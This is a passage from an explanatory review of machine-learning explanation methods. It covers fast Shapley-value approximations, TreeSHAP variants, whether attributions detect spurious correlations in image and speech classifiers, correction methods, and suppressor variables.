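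KernelSHAP solves this problem from scratch for every applicant. FastSHAP instead trains a network that takes in an applicant x and outputs attributions φ(x), and it uses the same squared error as the training signal. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a past applicant and a random coalition, with the weights above.
2. Run the network to get an attribution for each feature.
3. Add up the attributions, compare the total with v(N) − v(∅), and divide any gap equally among the features.
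4. Compute v(S) and compare its distance from v(∅) with the sum of the attributions for the visible features.
5. Adjust the network slightly to reduce the squared difference.

Step 3 enforces the constraint. If the network outputs −14 for income and −7 for debt, the total is −21 instead of −25, so step 3 adds −2 to each, giving −16 and −9. These attributions are still not exact, but overall they are closer to the true values of −15 and −10. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the attributions as a whole further from the true values.

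Training does not require any true Shapley values. A single coalition provides little information about one applicant, but the network trains on many coalitions for many similar applicants, and the outputs with the lowest average error are the Shapley values. This guarantee holds if the network is flexible enough, has enough data and is trained to the best solution, but in practice training stops short of that solution.

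### When does the training pay for itself?

An amortised explainer needs a lot of computation for training before it can explain anything. It saves time overall only when the number of explanations exceeds the training time divided by the time saved on each one. Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP for about 694 minutes to explain a classifier of small photographs. It then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, compared with 454 minutes for KernelSHAP. At that rate, FastSHAP takes less total time than KernelSHAP, including training, after about 1,530 images.

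Integrated gradients, however, took 0.91 minutes for the same 1,000 images. FastSHAP would need about 800,000 images to break even with integrated gradients, so the reason to prefer it would have to be the quality of its explanations. When Jethani and colleagues removed the regions that each method ranked highest, the classifier's accuracy fell further with FastSHAP's rankings than with those of integrated gradients.

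The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same. A bank that retrains its model and explainer every month has to reach the break-even point every month.

### Models that explain their own predictions

Some developers build the explanation into the model. Sena and Azevedo did this with ShapPFN in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). ShapPFN is a transformer that reads a table of labelled records and a new case, then predicts the new case's label without further training. It outputs a base value and one contribution per feature, and adds them up to get its prediction.

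This design guarantees that the contributions add up, but not that they are Shapley values. For the refused applicant, −24 and −1 add up to −25, and so do −15 and −10. Sena and Azevedo therefore added a second goal to the training. The software hides some features, fills them in from random rows and averages the model's predictions. It then penalises the model if that average differs from the base value plus the contributions of the visible features.

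In a test on 14 datasets, each with 50 explained cases and 150 background rows, ShapPFN reduced the average time to compute contributions from 610 seconds with KernelSHAP to 0.06 seconds. These times appear to cover all 50 cases, which would mean about 12 seconds per explanation with KernelSHAP and a little over a millisecond with ShapPFN. Three slow datasets account for most of the KernelSHAP average, and its median is about 114 seconds.

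ShapPFN's contributions matched KernelSHAP's with an R-squared of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the added training goal, the same architecture reached 0.179. The goal did not make the predictions worse on average. ShapPFN and a similar model that gives no explanations both scored 0.848 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. The best model in the comparison scored 0.872.

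The bank's 30 features are more than this test covered. Sena and Azevedo trained ShapPFN on artificial tables with two to five features, and they checked its explanations only on datasets with about ten features or fewer because KernelSHAP took too long on larger ones. ShapPFN's predictions were slightly worse than a random forest's on a standard set of 1,000 loan records with about 20 features, and they did not compare its explanations for those loans with KernelSHAP's.

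In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) found a way to do the training once and use it for several image models. They started with a general model that divides each picture into 49 patches. They trained one copy to classify pictures, and another to classify them and also reproduce KernelSHAP's scores for the patches. Subtracting the first copy's parameters from the second's leaves a list of numbers that represents the ability to explain. They then added 0.7 times this list to the parameters of classifiers for other tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, which had started from the same general model.

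Computing the KernelSHAP scores for 1.28 million training images took an estimated 91.4 hours on one graphics processor, and training the two copies took another 9 hours. After that, a modified classifier needed about 0.39 milliseconds per image for the prediction and explanation together, compared with 257 milliseconds for KernelSHAP with 500 samples. These averages come from different batch settings, so their ratio isn't reliable. The researchers estimate that the method saves time overall only after 1.41 million explanations. Ten classifiers that each handle one image per second would reach that number in 1.6 days, but a hospital with a few hundred scans a week would need decades.

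Adding the explanations also changes the classifier. Average accuracy across ten tasks fell only from 89.0% to 88.6%, but on a task with many similar car models it fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. An organisation whose classifier has already passed an audit may not want to change it.

### How accurate are the fast explanations?

ShapPFN's agreement with KernelSHAP is good evidence on datasets with few features, where KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition and its values are exact for the chosen background rows. With 49 patches, KernelSHAP has to sample coalitions, so its values are noisy. Yoshikawa and colleagues ran it twice on the same classifiers, with 500 samples each time, and compared the ten highest-ranked patches. On average, the two runs shared only three or four of the ten, compared with about two for random selections.

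The modified classifiers agreed with the original KernelSHAP run better than the repeat run did, and better than even a new run with 1,000 samples. This is possible because a network trained on a million noisy explanations can average out much of the noise. Low agreement with KernelSHAP may therefore be due to noise in KernelSHAP's own estimates.

High agreement with KernelSHAP can also mislead. Yoshikawa and colleagues retrained their explaining model on shuffled data, in which each picture was paired with another picture's explanation. The retrained model still achieved 96% of the original's improvement in matching KernelSHAP's rankings of patches. Most of that improvement must have come from patterns common to many pictures, perhaps that patches near the centre tend to matter. For the single most important patch, the retrained model achieved only 57% of the improvement, so the original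 had also learned something about individual pictures. The researchers then tested the explanations more directly by covering the highest-ranked patches and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. Across this and three similar measures, the built-in explanations did at least as well as KernelSHAP's in 36 of 40 comparisons.

Amortised explainers such as FastSHAP are least useful for unusual cases. FastSHAP's training minimises the average error, so if the bank has seen only three applicants with very high incomes and enormous debts, they hardly affect the result. Jethani and colleagues tested it on cases set aside from the same data as the training cases, so their results are weak evidence of its accuracy for such applicants. Rerunning FastSHAP doesn't reveal its errors, because it gives the same answer every time, while KernelSHAP relies on sampling, so the bank can run it twice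 to see whether the answers differ and add samples until they settle.

Yoshikawa and colleagues may have found an example of such errors when they trained a separate amortised explainer on everyday photographs and applied it to classifiers for ten other kinds of image. The explainer beat random attributions in 38 of 40 comparisons. The two failures were on satellite images, where KernelSHAP beat random attributions on every measure. But both the classifiers and the images were new to the explainer, so the test can't separate their effects.

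In the same experiment, the explainer had never seen any of the ten classifiers, yet its attributions were mostly better than random. If a bank retrained its model but kept the old explainer, the explainer would therefore probably still produce plausible explanations, and the correction step would make their errors harder to notice. Suppose the bank's new model ignores debt and still gives the refused applicant 45, against an average of 70. The correct attributions are now −25 for income and 0 for debt. The old explainer outputs −15 and −10, which also add up to −25, so checking the total would not reveal the error. To catch it, the bank would have to run a slower method on a sample of its cases.

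A model that produces its own explanations is less exposed to this problem, because retraining updates both parts together, provided that the training still rewards accurate attributions. Explaining decisions afterwards avoids the approximation, since an overnight job can take two seconds per applicant or use far more samples than a live system. But the bank then has to keep the applicant's data, the background rows and the exact version of the model that made each decision, so that it doesn't explain an old refusal with a newer model.

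### A fast answer to which question?

The bank may still be computing the wrong quantity. TreeSHAP has a path-dependent version, which uses the branch shares described above, and an interventional version, which uses background rows. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two disagree whenever features are correlated. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) claims exactness for the path-dependent version only under the tree walk's definition of hidden features.

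A simpler, hypothetical lender gives a score of 40 to applicants with both a low income and high debt, and 80 to everyone else. Of its 100 past borrowers, 40 had a low income, 40 had high debt and 30 had both. An engineer can write this rule as a tree that splits on income first or as one that splits on debt first, and the two trees give every applicant the same score. For an applicant who scores 40, path-dependent TreeSHAP attributes −21 points to income and −7 to debt if the tree splits on income first. If it splits on debt first, the numbers swap.

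The difference comes from the branch shares. In the tree that splits on income first, the shares for debt are calculated only from low-income borrowers, three quarters of whom had high debt. The share for income is calculated from all borrowers, 40% of whom had a low income, even when the applicant's high debt is known. The tree that splits on debt first reverses this. The interventional version gives −14 to each feature with either tree.

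Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that path-dependent values can differ between equivalent trees, and say they are the most widely used because they are quick to compute. Speed is now a weaker reason to choose them, because Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, sped up the interventional version. They turned each leaf into a logical condition, such as "income is visible and debt is hidden". Background rows that would take the same turns on the way to a leaf have the same effect there, so the software can count them together instead of running the model on each. With 5 million background rows and 127 features, they explained 3 million cases in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, or about 54 microseconds each. The fastest earlier result on any hardware was 44 minutes.

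Nadel and Wettenstein call interventional values the most accurate of the common choices, but that depends on what the user wants to know. FastSHAP approximates conditional values by default, using another model that predicts the score from incomplete applications. Jethani and colleagues chose this partly because the result reflects the information a feature carries, not just whether the model's formula uses it. An auditor checking whether the formula uses an applicant's age would want interventional values. FastSHAP can be trained to produce either kind, and either way it then takes a single pass.

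## Can an explanation reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation?

If the bank can compute a faithful attribution in time for its decision, the attribution describes what the model does, including any reliance on spurious correlations. Researchers call a model that relies on such correlations a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped at the right number when he saw the people watching him change their posture.

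Ordinary testing often misses a model's reliance on a spurious correlation because the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a model to find cancer in microscope images from two hospitals. They picked the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other, whose images had a different colour cast. The model was right 99% of the time on new images with the same imbalance. When each hospital supplied as many healthy images as cancerous ones, accuracy fell to 55%.

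### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes the best-known case, a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's output, dividing it at each step among the numbers that produced it, until every pixel has a share. In some photographs, the largest shares went to a copyright tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. To check whether the tag mattered, the researchers removed it, and the model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the model classified the car as a horse.

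In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined models that seemed to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays in the training data came largely from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The heatmaps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images as well as the lungs. The models performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, mention a more direct check by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in the X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers did just as well without them.

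One of the companies that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed in 2020 analysed facial expressions. Its heatmaps suggested that a detector for raised cheeks relied on pixels around the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth is a good predictor in most photographs. The evidence is limited to a heatmap and the company's own account. To confirm the suspicion, engineers would need to test the detector on photographs of people who smile without raising their cheeks, or raise their cheeks without smiling, and see whether it responds to the mouth or the cheeks.

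A heatmap raised the suspicion in each of these cases, but confirming it took edited images or new data. It also helped that the shortcuts were easy to recognise, because anyone can see that a copyright tag isn't part of a horse. These cases are all successes, and nobody publishes the result when an engineer misses a shortcut in a heatmap. To find out how often explanations work, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know.

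### A test with planted signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in the training images for three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. To the images of one class, they added a hospital tag that read "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand task, for example, the tag appeared on the X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty, so a model could recognise that class from the tag alone.

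The researchers then had to verify that a model had really learned the shortcut. They took images without the signal that the model had placed in some other class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the marked class:

spurious score = P( f(x with signal) = marked class, given that f(x) ≠ marked class )

Here f(x) is the class the model assigns to image x. A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

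With both kinds of model in hand, Adebayo and colleagues could measure the reliability of an explanation method in three ways:

- Known signal: they gave a spurious model an image with the signal and compared its heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the signal. A high similarity is good.
- Cause for concern: they gave a spurious model and a normal one the same image without the signal, and compared the two heatmaps. A high similarity is bad, because an engineer who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual about the spurious model.
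- False alarm: they gave both models an image with the signal and compared the heatmaps. A high similarity is bad here too, because the normal model then looks as if it used the signal. In a variant, they compared the normal model's heatmap directly with the ideal one.

They measured similarity with an index that compares brightness, contrast and local structure in two images. It equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for random ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the tag on hand X-rays, they obtained:

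| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: spurious model against the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: normal model against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm: normal model against spurious model | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Cause for concern: both models, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

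SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many slightly noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

The first row shows that all four methods marked the tag when a model used it. An engineer who suspected the tag could run a tagged X-ray through the model and see the tag highlighted. But the second row shows that the methods also marked the tag, though less clearly, when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal better for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity in every row of the table, including those where high similarity is undesirable. According to earlier research that Adebayo and colleagues cite, methods of this type hardly respond to the parameters in a network's upper layers. Guided backpropagation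 may therefore mark crisp text whether or not the model uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that heatmaps of ordinary images gave no sign of the problem. The figures only partly support this. Three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal models looked rather different. But an engineer with a single model has no second heatmap for comparison, and two normal models trained from different random starting values might have heatmaps that differ just as much.

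The blurred background was harder to detect. In the hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal was only 0.13 to 0.21 for spurious models, even when the image contained the blur. Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so these figures are less reliable than those for the tag. Difficulty with blur is to be expected, because a heatmap can colour the background but can't show whether the model responds to its blurriness or to something else there. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) adds that attributions can miss a reliance on size, position or colour, and can't highlight a feature that is absent from the image.

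Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other types of explanation. In a concept-based explanation, an engineer chooses a concept, such as "hospital tag", and collects images that show it and images that don't. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the numbers they produce in a hidden layer of the network. This gives a direction in that layer for the concept, and the engineer measures how a class's score changes along it. The method detected the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. When the researchers tested only the concepts a radiologist would choose, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models.

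The last type used influence functions to rank the training images. If a model was spurious and the engineer asked about a tagged X-ray, more of the top-ranked images had tags. But the engineer would have to pick a tagged X-ray and then notice what the results had in common. A standard quality check could also mislead. It counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the image under study, and spurious models scored better than normal ones, presumably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

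### What people made of the explanations

A similarity index can't show whether a person would notice a suspicious heatmap, so Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group beforehand about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one type of explanation. The median ratings were:

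| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the uninformed groups rejected the spurious model. Their median rating was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, and Adebayo and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant. The explanations raised some doubts, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a launch. People shown influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so they weren't distinguishing between the two models.

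Among participants who knew what to look for, only those given concept-based explanations rated the spurious model below the midpoint of the scale. This may be because a concept score comes with a name, while someone viewing a heatmap has to work out what a coloured patch means. Medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure, though. Informed participants without any explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, which only makes sense as noise. The participants also judged dog breeds, and a radiologist who reads hand X-rays every day might be quicker to notice that a model relies on a tag.

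### Signs that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human judge with a second model that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a model that relies on a spurious correlation or a normal one.

They used two sets of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of solid objects in a room. Their artificial signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise across the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

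The name of the score comes from information theory. The lowest average loss that any detector can achieve, in bits, is:

minimum loss = 1 − D(explanations of spurious models, explanations of normal models)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the detectors were not good enough for the loss to be a reliable estimate of D, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead, where 50% is no better than guessing. The ranges below cover the three signals:

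| Explanation | Flat shapes | Solid objects |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap from integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Every figure is above 50%. With heatmaps of the solid objects, the detector was right at least 98% of the time, even for images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class the signal marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

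They also found a weakness in the similarity index that Adebayo and colleagues used. When they filled heatmaps with pure noise, the known-signal measure was still 0.965, against 1 for a perfect explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the index seems to depend heavily on the kind of image and how the software scales it. The detector did better, with an accuracy of 51% on pure noise.

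This result shows that the information exists, at least in toy images, which corrects the claim that explanations are useless for unknown signals. But it doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because the signal was unknown only to the people using the detector. The detector had been trained on 140 models with labels that recorded which of them used this particular signal. An engineer with one suspect model has no such collection. To build it, she would need to know which signal to plant, and then she could add that signal to a few images and compute the spurious score. A more useful detector would be trained on many kinds of shortcut and recognise a new one, but Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested theirs on the same kind.

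### Searching through many heatmaps

Another approach is to help people look in the right place. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in their 2019 paper for this purpose. The software computes a heatmap for every training image and then a similarity for each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example:

sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

The similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they become less alike, at a rate set by σ. The software links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with strong links between their members and weak links to the rest. Horse pictures that the model recognises by their copyright tag all have a bright corner in the heatmap, so they should form a separate group. A person then inspects a few images from each group instead of thousands of images.

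Delzer and Bender tested how well this works when the revealing cases are rare. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with ten in each rare group, such as cancerous tissue from the hospital that mostly supplied healthy tissue. In a synthetic task where the model should have judged the brightness of a small square but used the background, SpRAy sorted the images almost perfectly. It did much worse on photographs of faces in which bold watermarks were correlated with smiles. Of 30 unsmiling faces that it put in the bold-watermark group, only six belonged there. In a third task, where the model had to recognise blond hair and most of the blond people in the training data were women, Delzer and Bender found no usable groups.

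Automatic grouping almost never succeeded, so even for the better results, Delzer and Bender had to try many settings and then draw the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated their results.

Some of the apparent failures may well have revealed shortcuts that nobody had planted. In the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a few with a black bar across them, all of which showed healthy tissue. In the hair task, it often sorted the faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the models relied on these patterns, as they had no labels for the bars or the backgrounds. A search for unknown shortcuts should find patterns like these, but each is only a suspicion until someone tests the model on edited or new images.

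### Correcting the model

Once engineers have identified a shortcut, they can try to remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing so:

- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) continues training and gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst.
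- P-ClArC finds the direction in a hidden layer that stands for the spurious feature and removes it from every image's representation.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the model during training if its output changes along it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates new images that contradict the shortcut and adds them to the training data.

The groups are the four combinations of class and spurious feature, such as blond men. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four groups so that a rare group counts as much as a common one:

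| Task and spurious feature | Before | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer; hospital, two rare groups | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
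| Cancer; hospital, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Growth stage of egg follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Correction usually helped, but rarely enough to produce a good model. A smile detector with 80% accuracy is still poor, and two of the methods did not help at all in the cancer task with one rare group.

Delzer and Bender also gave the first four methods the true group of every image, which engineers seldom have in practice. When the groups came from SpRAy instead, results were mostly worse. With those groups, RR-ClArC reached only 68.8% on the follicle images, lower than before the correction. Settings were also hard to choose, because most validation sets contained just two images from each rare group and a bad setting could look good by luck.

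Counterfactual knowledge distillation is the most relevant method for unknown shortcuts because it doesn't need group labels. As Bender and colleagues describe it, a generator searches for a small, realistic change to each training image that alters the model's decision. The changed image is a counterfactual explanation. A teacher then judges whether the change has also altered the true class. If the generator turns a blond woman into a blond man and the model's answer switches from "blond" to "not blond", the teacher rejects the switch because the hair is still blond. The new image joins the training data with the label "blond", and the model trains again. This works even if the original data contain no blond men.

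The follicle images are an example of the method applied to a shortcut that nobody deliberately added. They come from tests of whether chemicals harm rats' ovaries, in which staff count egg follicles at different stages of growth. Biologists tell the stages apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Before the correction, the generator changed the model's decision by resizing the follicle, but afterwards it had to change the cells inside. A biologist could understand such a pair of images without knowing anything about machine learning.

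The method depends heavily on the quality of the generated images. Bender and colleagues tried four generators on the cancer task with two rare groups, where the original model's accuracy was 55.3%. One raised accuracy to 78.7%, one made no difference, and two made the model worse. They note that the generator can get stuck or favour changes that affect few pixels. Generating the images takes far more computation than any of the other methods does.

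The teacher supplies knowledge that the training data lack. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another model trained on data without the spurious correlation, which an engineer with a suspect model usually doesn't have. In a smaller test on the synthetic squares, a human teacher also improved the model. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher's answers with random ones, the model's accuracy fell to chance.

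Both papers report good results for this method, but they aren't independent confirmations. Bender helped invent the method, Delzer and Bender worked on both papers, and the papers share most of their figures. Delzer and Bender also acknowledge that they put reweighting at a disadvantage by retraining the last layer on images the model had already seen instead of held-out ones.

Larger models have the same problem. Bender and colleagues tested UNI, a foundation model trained on a large collection of tissue images. With a simple classifier on top, its average accuracy across the four groups was 70.6% before correction and 75.2% afterwards.

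### Taking away the evidence

Engineers can also test for shortcuts without an explanation, by removing the part of the input that should matter. If the model still works, it must be using something else. Jouaiti and Ma did this with recordings that researchers use to develop tests for depression, Parkinson's disease and dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. They were following up a finding by Liu and colleagues, whose model detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts of interviews.

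Jouaiti and Ma trained separate models on the full recordings, on the first second and on the parts without speech. The first second usually contained silence, setup noise or the experimenter's voice, except in Neurovoz, one of the two Parkinson's datasets, and UCLASS, a dataset of people who stutter. UCLASS had no healthy speakers, so there the models had to identify where the recording took place. The scores below combine missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect model would score 1:

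| Dataset | Full recording | First second | Without speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria (TORGO) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Depression (DAIC-WoZ) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Parkinson's disease (Neurovoz) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Parkinson's disease (MDVR-KCL) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Recording site (UCLASS) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

These results are for unprocessed sound and a set of 88 acoustic features. The dysarthria model did better without speech than with it, and one of the Parkinson's models did about equally well either way. The other Parkinson's model did clearly worse without speech, as a model that relies on speech should. The depression result is less impressive than it looks, because about 76% of the speakers were not depressed and a model that always answered "not depressed" would also score around 0.66. The dysarthria result is very rough because it comes from only 15 speakers,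 about three of whom were in the test set.

Jouaiti and Ma then computed Shapley values for the dysarthria models and found that the most important features were related to loudness. That looked like a shortcut, since loudness depends on the microphone and how far away it is, so they adjusted all recordings to the same average loudness. After that, the most important features described variation in the resonances of the voice, which seemed much more likely to be a symptom. But a model trained on the parts without speech still scored 0.92, slightly more than before the adjustment. Adjusting the loudness had made the explanation more plausible without removing the information that let the model do without speech, and Jouaiti and Ma couldn't determine what that information was.

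### Why the model cannot settle what is spurious

Even the suspicion about loudness depended on knowledge from outside the model. Dysarthria can make people speak too softly or too loudly, so loudness may reflect the disorder as well as the microphone. A Shapley value for loudness combines the two effects. Separating them requires knowing how the recordings were made or making new ones with the same equipment for everyone.

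Size is a similar case in the follicle images. Growing follicles really are larger, so the correlation isn't an accident of the dataset, but Bender and colleagues call it spurious because biologists define the stages by layers of cells. A model that relies on size might be acceptable for a rough count, but not for a safety test in which a chemical could affect size and growth separately. Adebayo and colleagues likewise say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

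A better explanation method wouldn't solve this problem for the bank. Suppose its model adds five points for applicants who apply at a branch instead of online. One possible reason is that people who go to a branch tend to be more careful with money. Another is that the bank closed its branches during a recession, so the loans from its worst year were all online. The bank could have the same records in both cases, and would then train the same model. An attribution method uses only the model and the data, so it would return the same five points either way.

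If the first story is true, the extra points reflect a real difference between borrowers, but if the second is, they reflect when people applied, and the model will favour branch applicants for no good reason once the branches reopen. The attribution is still useful because it shows the engineers that the model uses the place of application, which they may not have known. However, a large attribution doesn't show that a feature is related to the outcome, since a suppressor variable can receive one by cancelling noise in another feature. To find out which story is true, the bank has to ask someone who remembers when the branches were closed, or test the model on loans from a year when they were open.

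## Why can a feature unrelated to the outcome receive a large attribution?

To interpret one feature, a model may need another that carries no information about the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading that is ordinary in an old patient may be a warning sign in a young one.

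Suppose healthy people have a blood pressure of 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. A healthy 70-year-old then has a reading of 135, and so does a 30-year-old with the disease. Blood pressure alone can't tell them apart, but a formula that includes age can:

score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

Everyone with the disease scores 20 and everyone without it scores 0. Suppose also that half the patients at every age have the disease, and that the average patient is 50. The average blood pressure is then 135 and the average score is 10. The sick 30-year-old scores 20, ten points above average. His blood pressure is exactly average, so its interventional Shapley value is 0, and his age gets all ten points. A doctor might conclude that the disease mainly affects the young, although it is equally common at every age.

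Age is a suppressor variable here, meaning a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The disease and age both influence blood pressure, so either could account for a given reading. At 135, an older patient is less likely to be ill than a younger one. Age therefore helps predict the disease only in combination with blood pressure. The model is already a single line of arithmetic, so replacing a complex model with an interpretable one wouldn't prevent the misunderstanding.

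### Two minimal examples

Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two features. In their Example A, the outcome Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are:

X₁ = Y + H₁

X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with an average of zero. They are independent of Y but correlated with each other, so X₂ contains no information about Y but does reveal part of the noise in X₁. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the weights of the best linear model, scaled so that their squares add up to 1:

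w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c × s₁/s₂)²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, and c is its correlation. If the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The feature that is independent of the outcome has a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the one that contains the signal.

The model can't reach its best accuracy without this weight. The best rule using X₁ alone gets 87% of cases right, and a rule using X₂ alone does no better than guessing. Using both features raises accuracy to 97%, because subtracting X₂ reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to about 0.29.

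In Example B, X₁ = Y − X₂, and X₂ is again independent of Y. The best model adds the two features, which recovers Y exactly, so its output is also independent of X₂. When Y is 1 and X₂ is 5, X₁ is −4. If both features average zero, the interventional Shapley values are −4 for X₁ and 5 for X₂. X₂ receives the larger attribution even though it has no relationship with the model's output across the data.

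Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on X₂ would not affect the output in Example B. That holds if X₁ responds as the equation requires: when X₂ rises from 5 to 6, X₁ falls from −4 to −5 and the output stays at 1. But if someone edits only X₂ in the model's input, the output rises to 2. Whether the model "uses" X₂ therefore depends on which change is meant. The same ambiguity exists in Example A, where the best model's output is unrelated to X₂ because the model removes all the noise that X₂ can predict.

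### Which methods credit suppressor variables?

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method has this property if:

feature j receives a significant non-zero attribution ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

Any method that credits X₂ in Example A lacks the property. Wilming and colleagues worked out what common methods return for the best linear model. For a case with X₁ = 0.2 and X₂ = −0.8, where the model's output is 0.71, the results are:

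| Method | X₁, related to the outcome | X₂, unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 0.91 | 0 |

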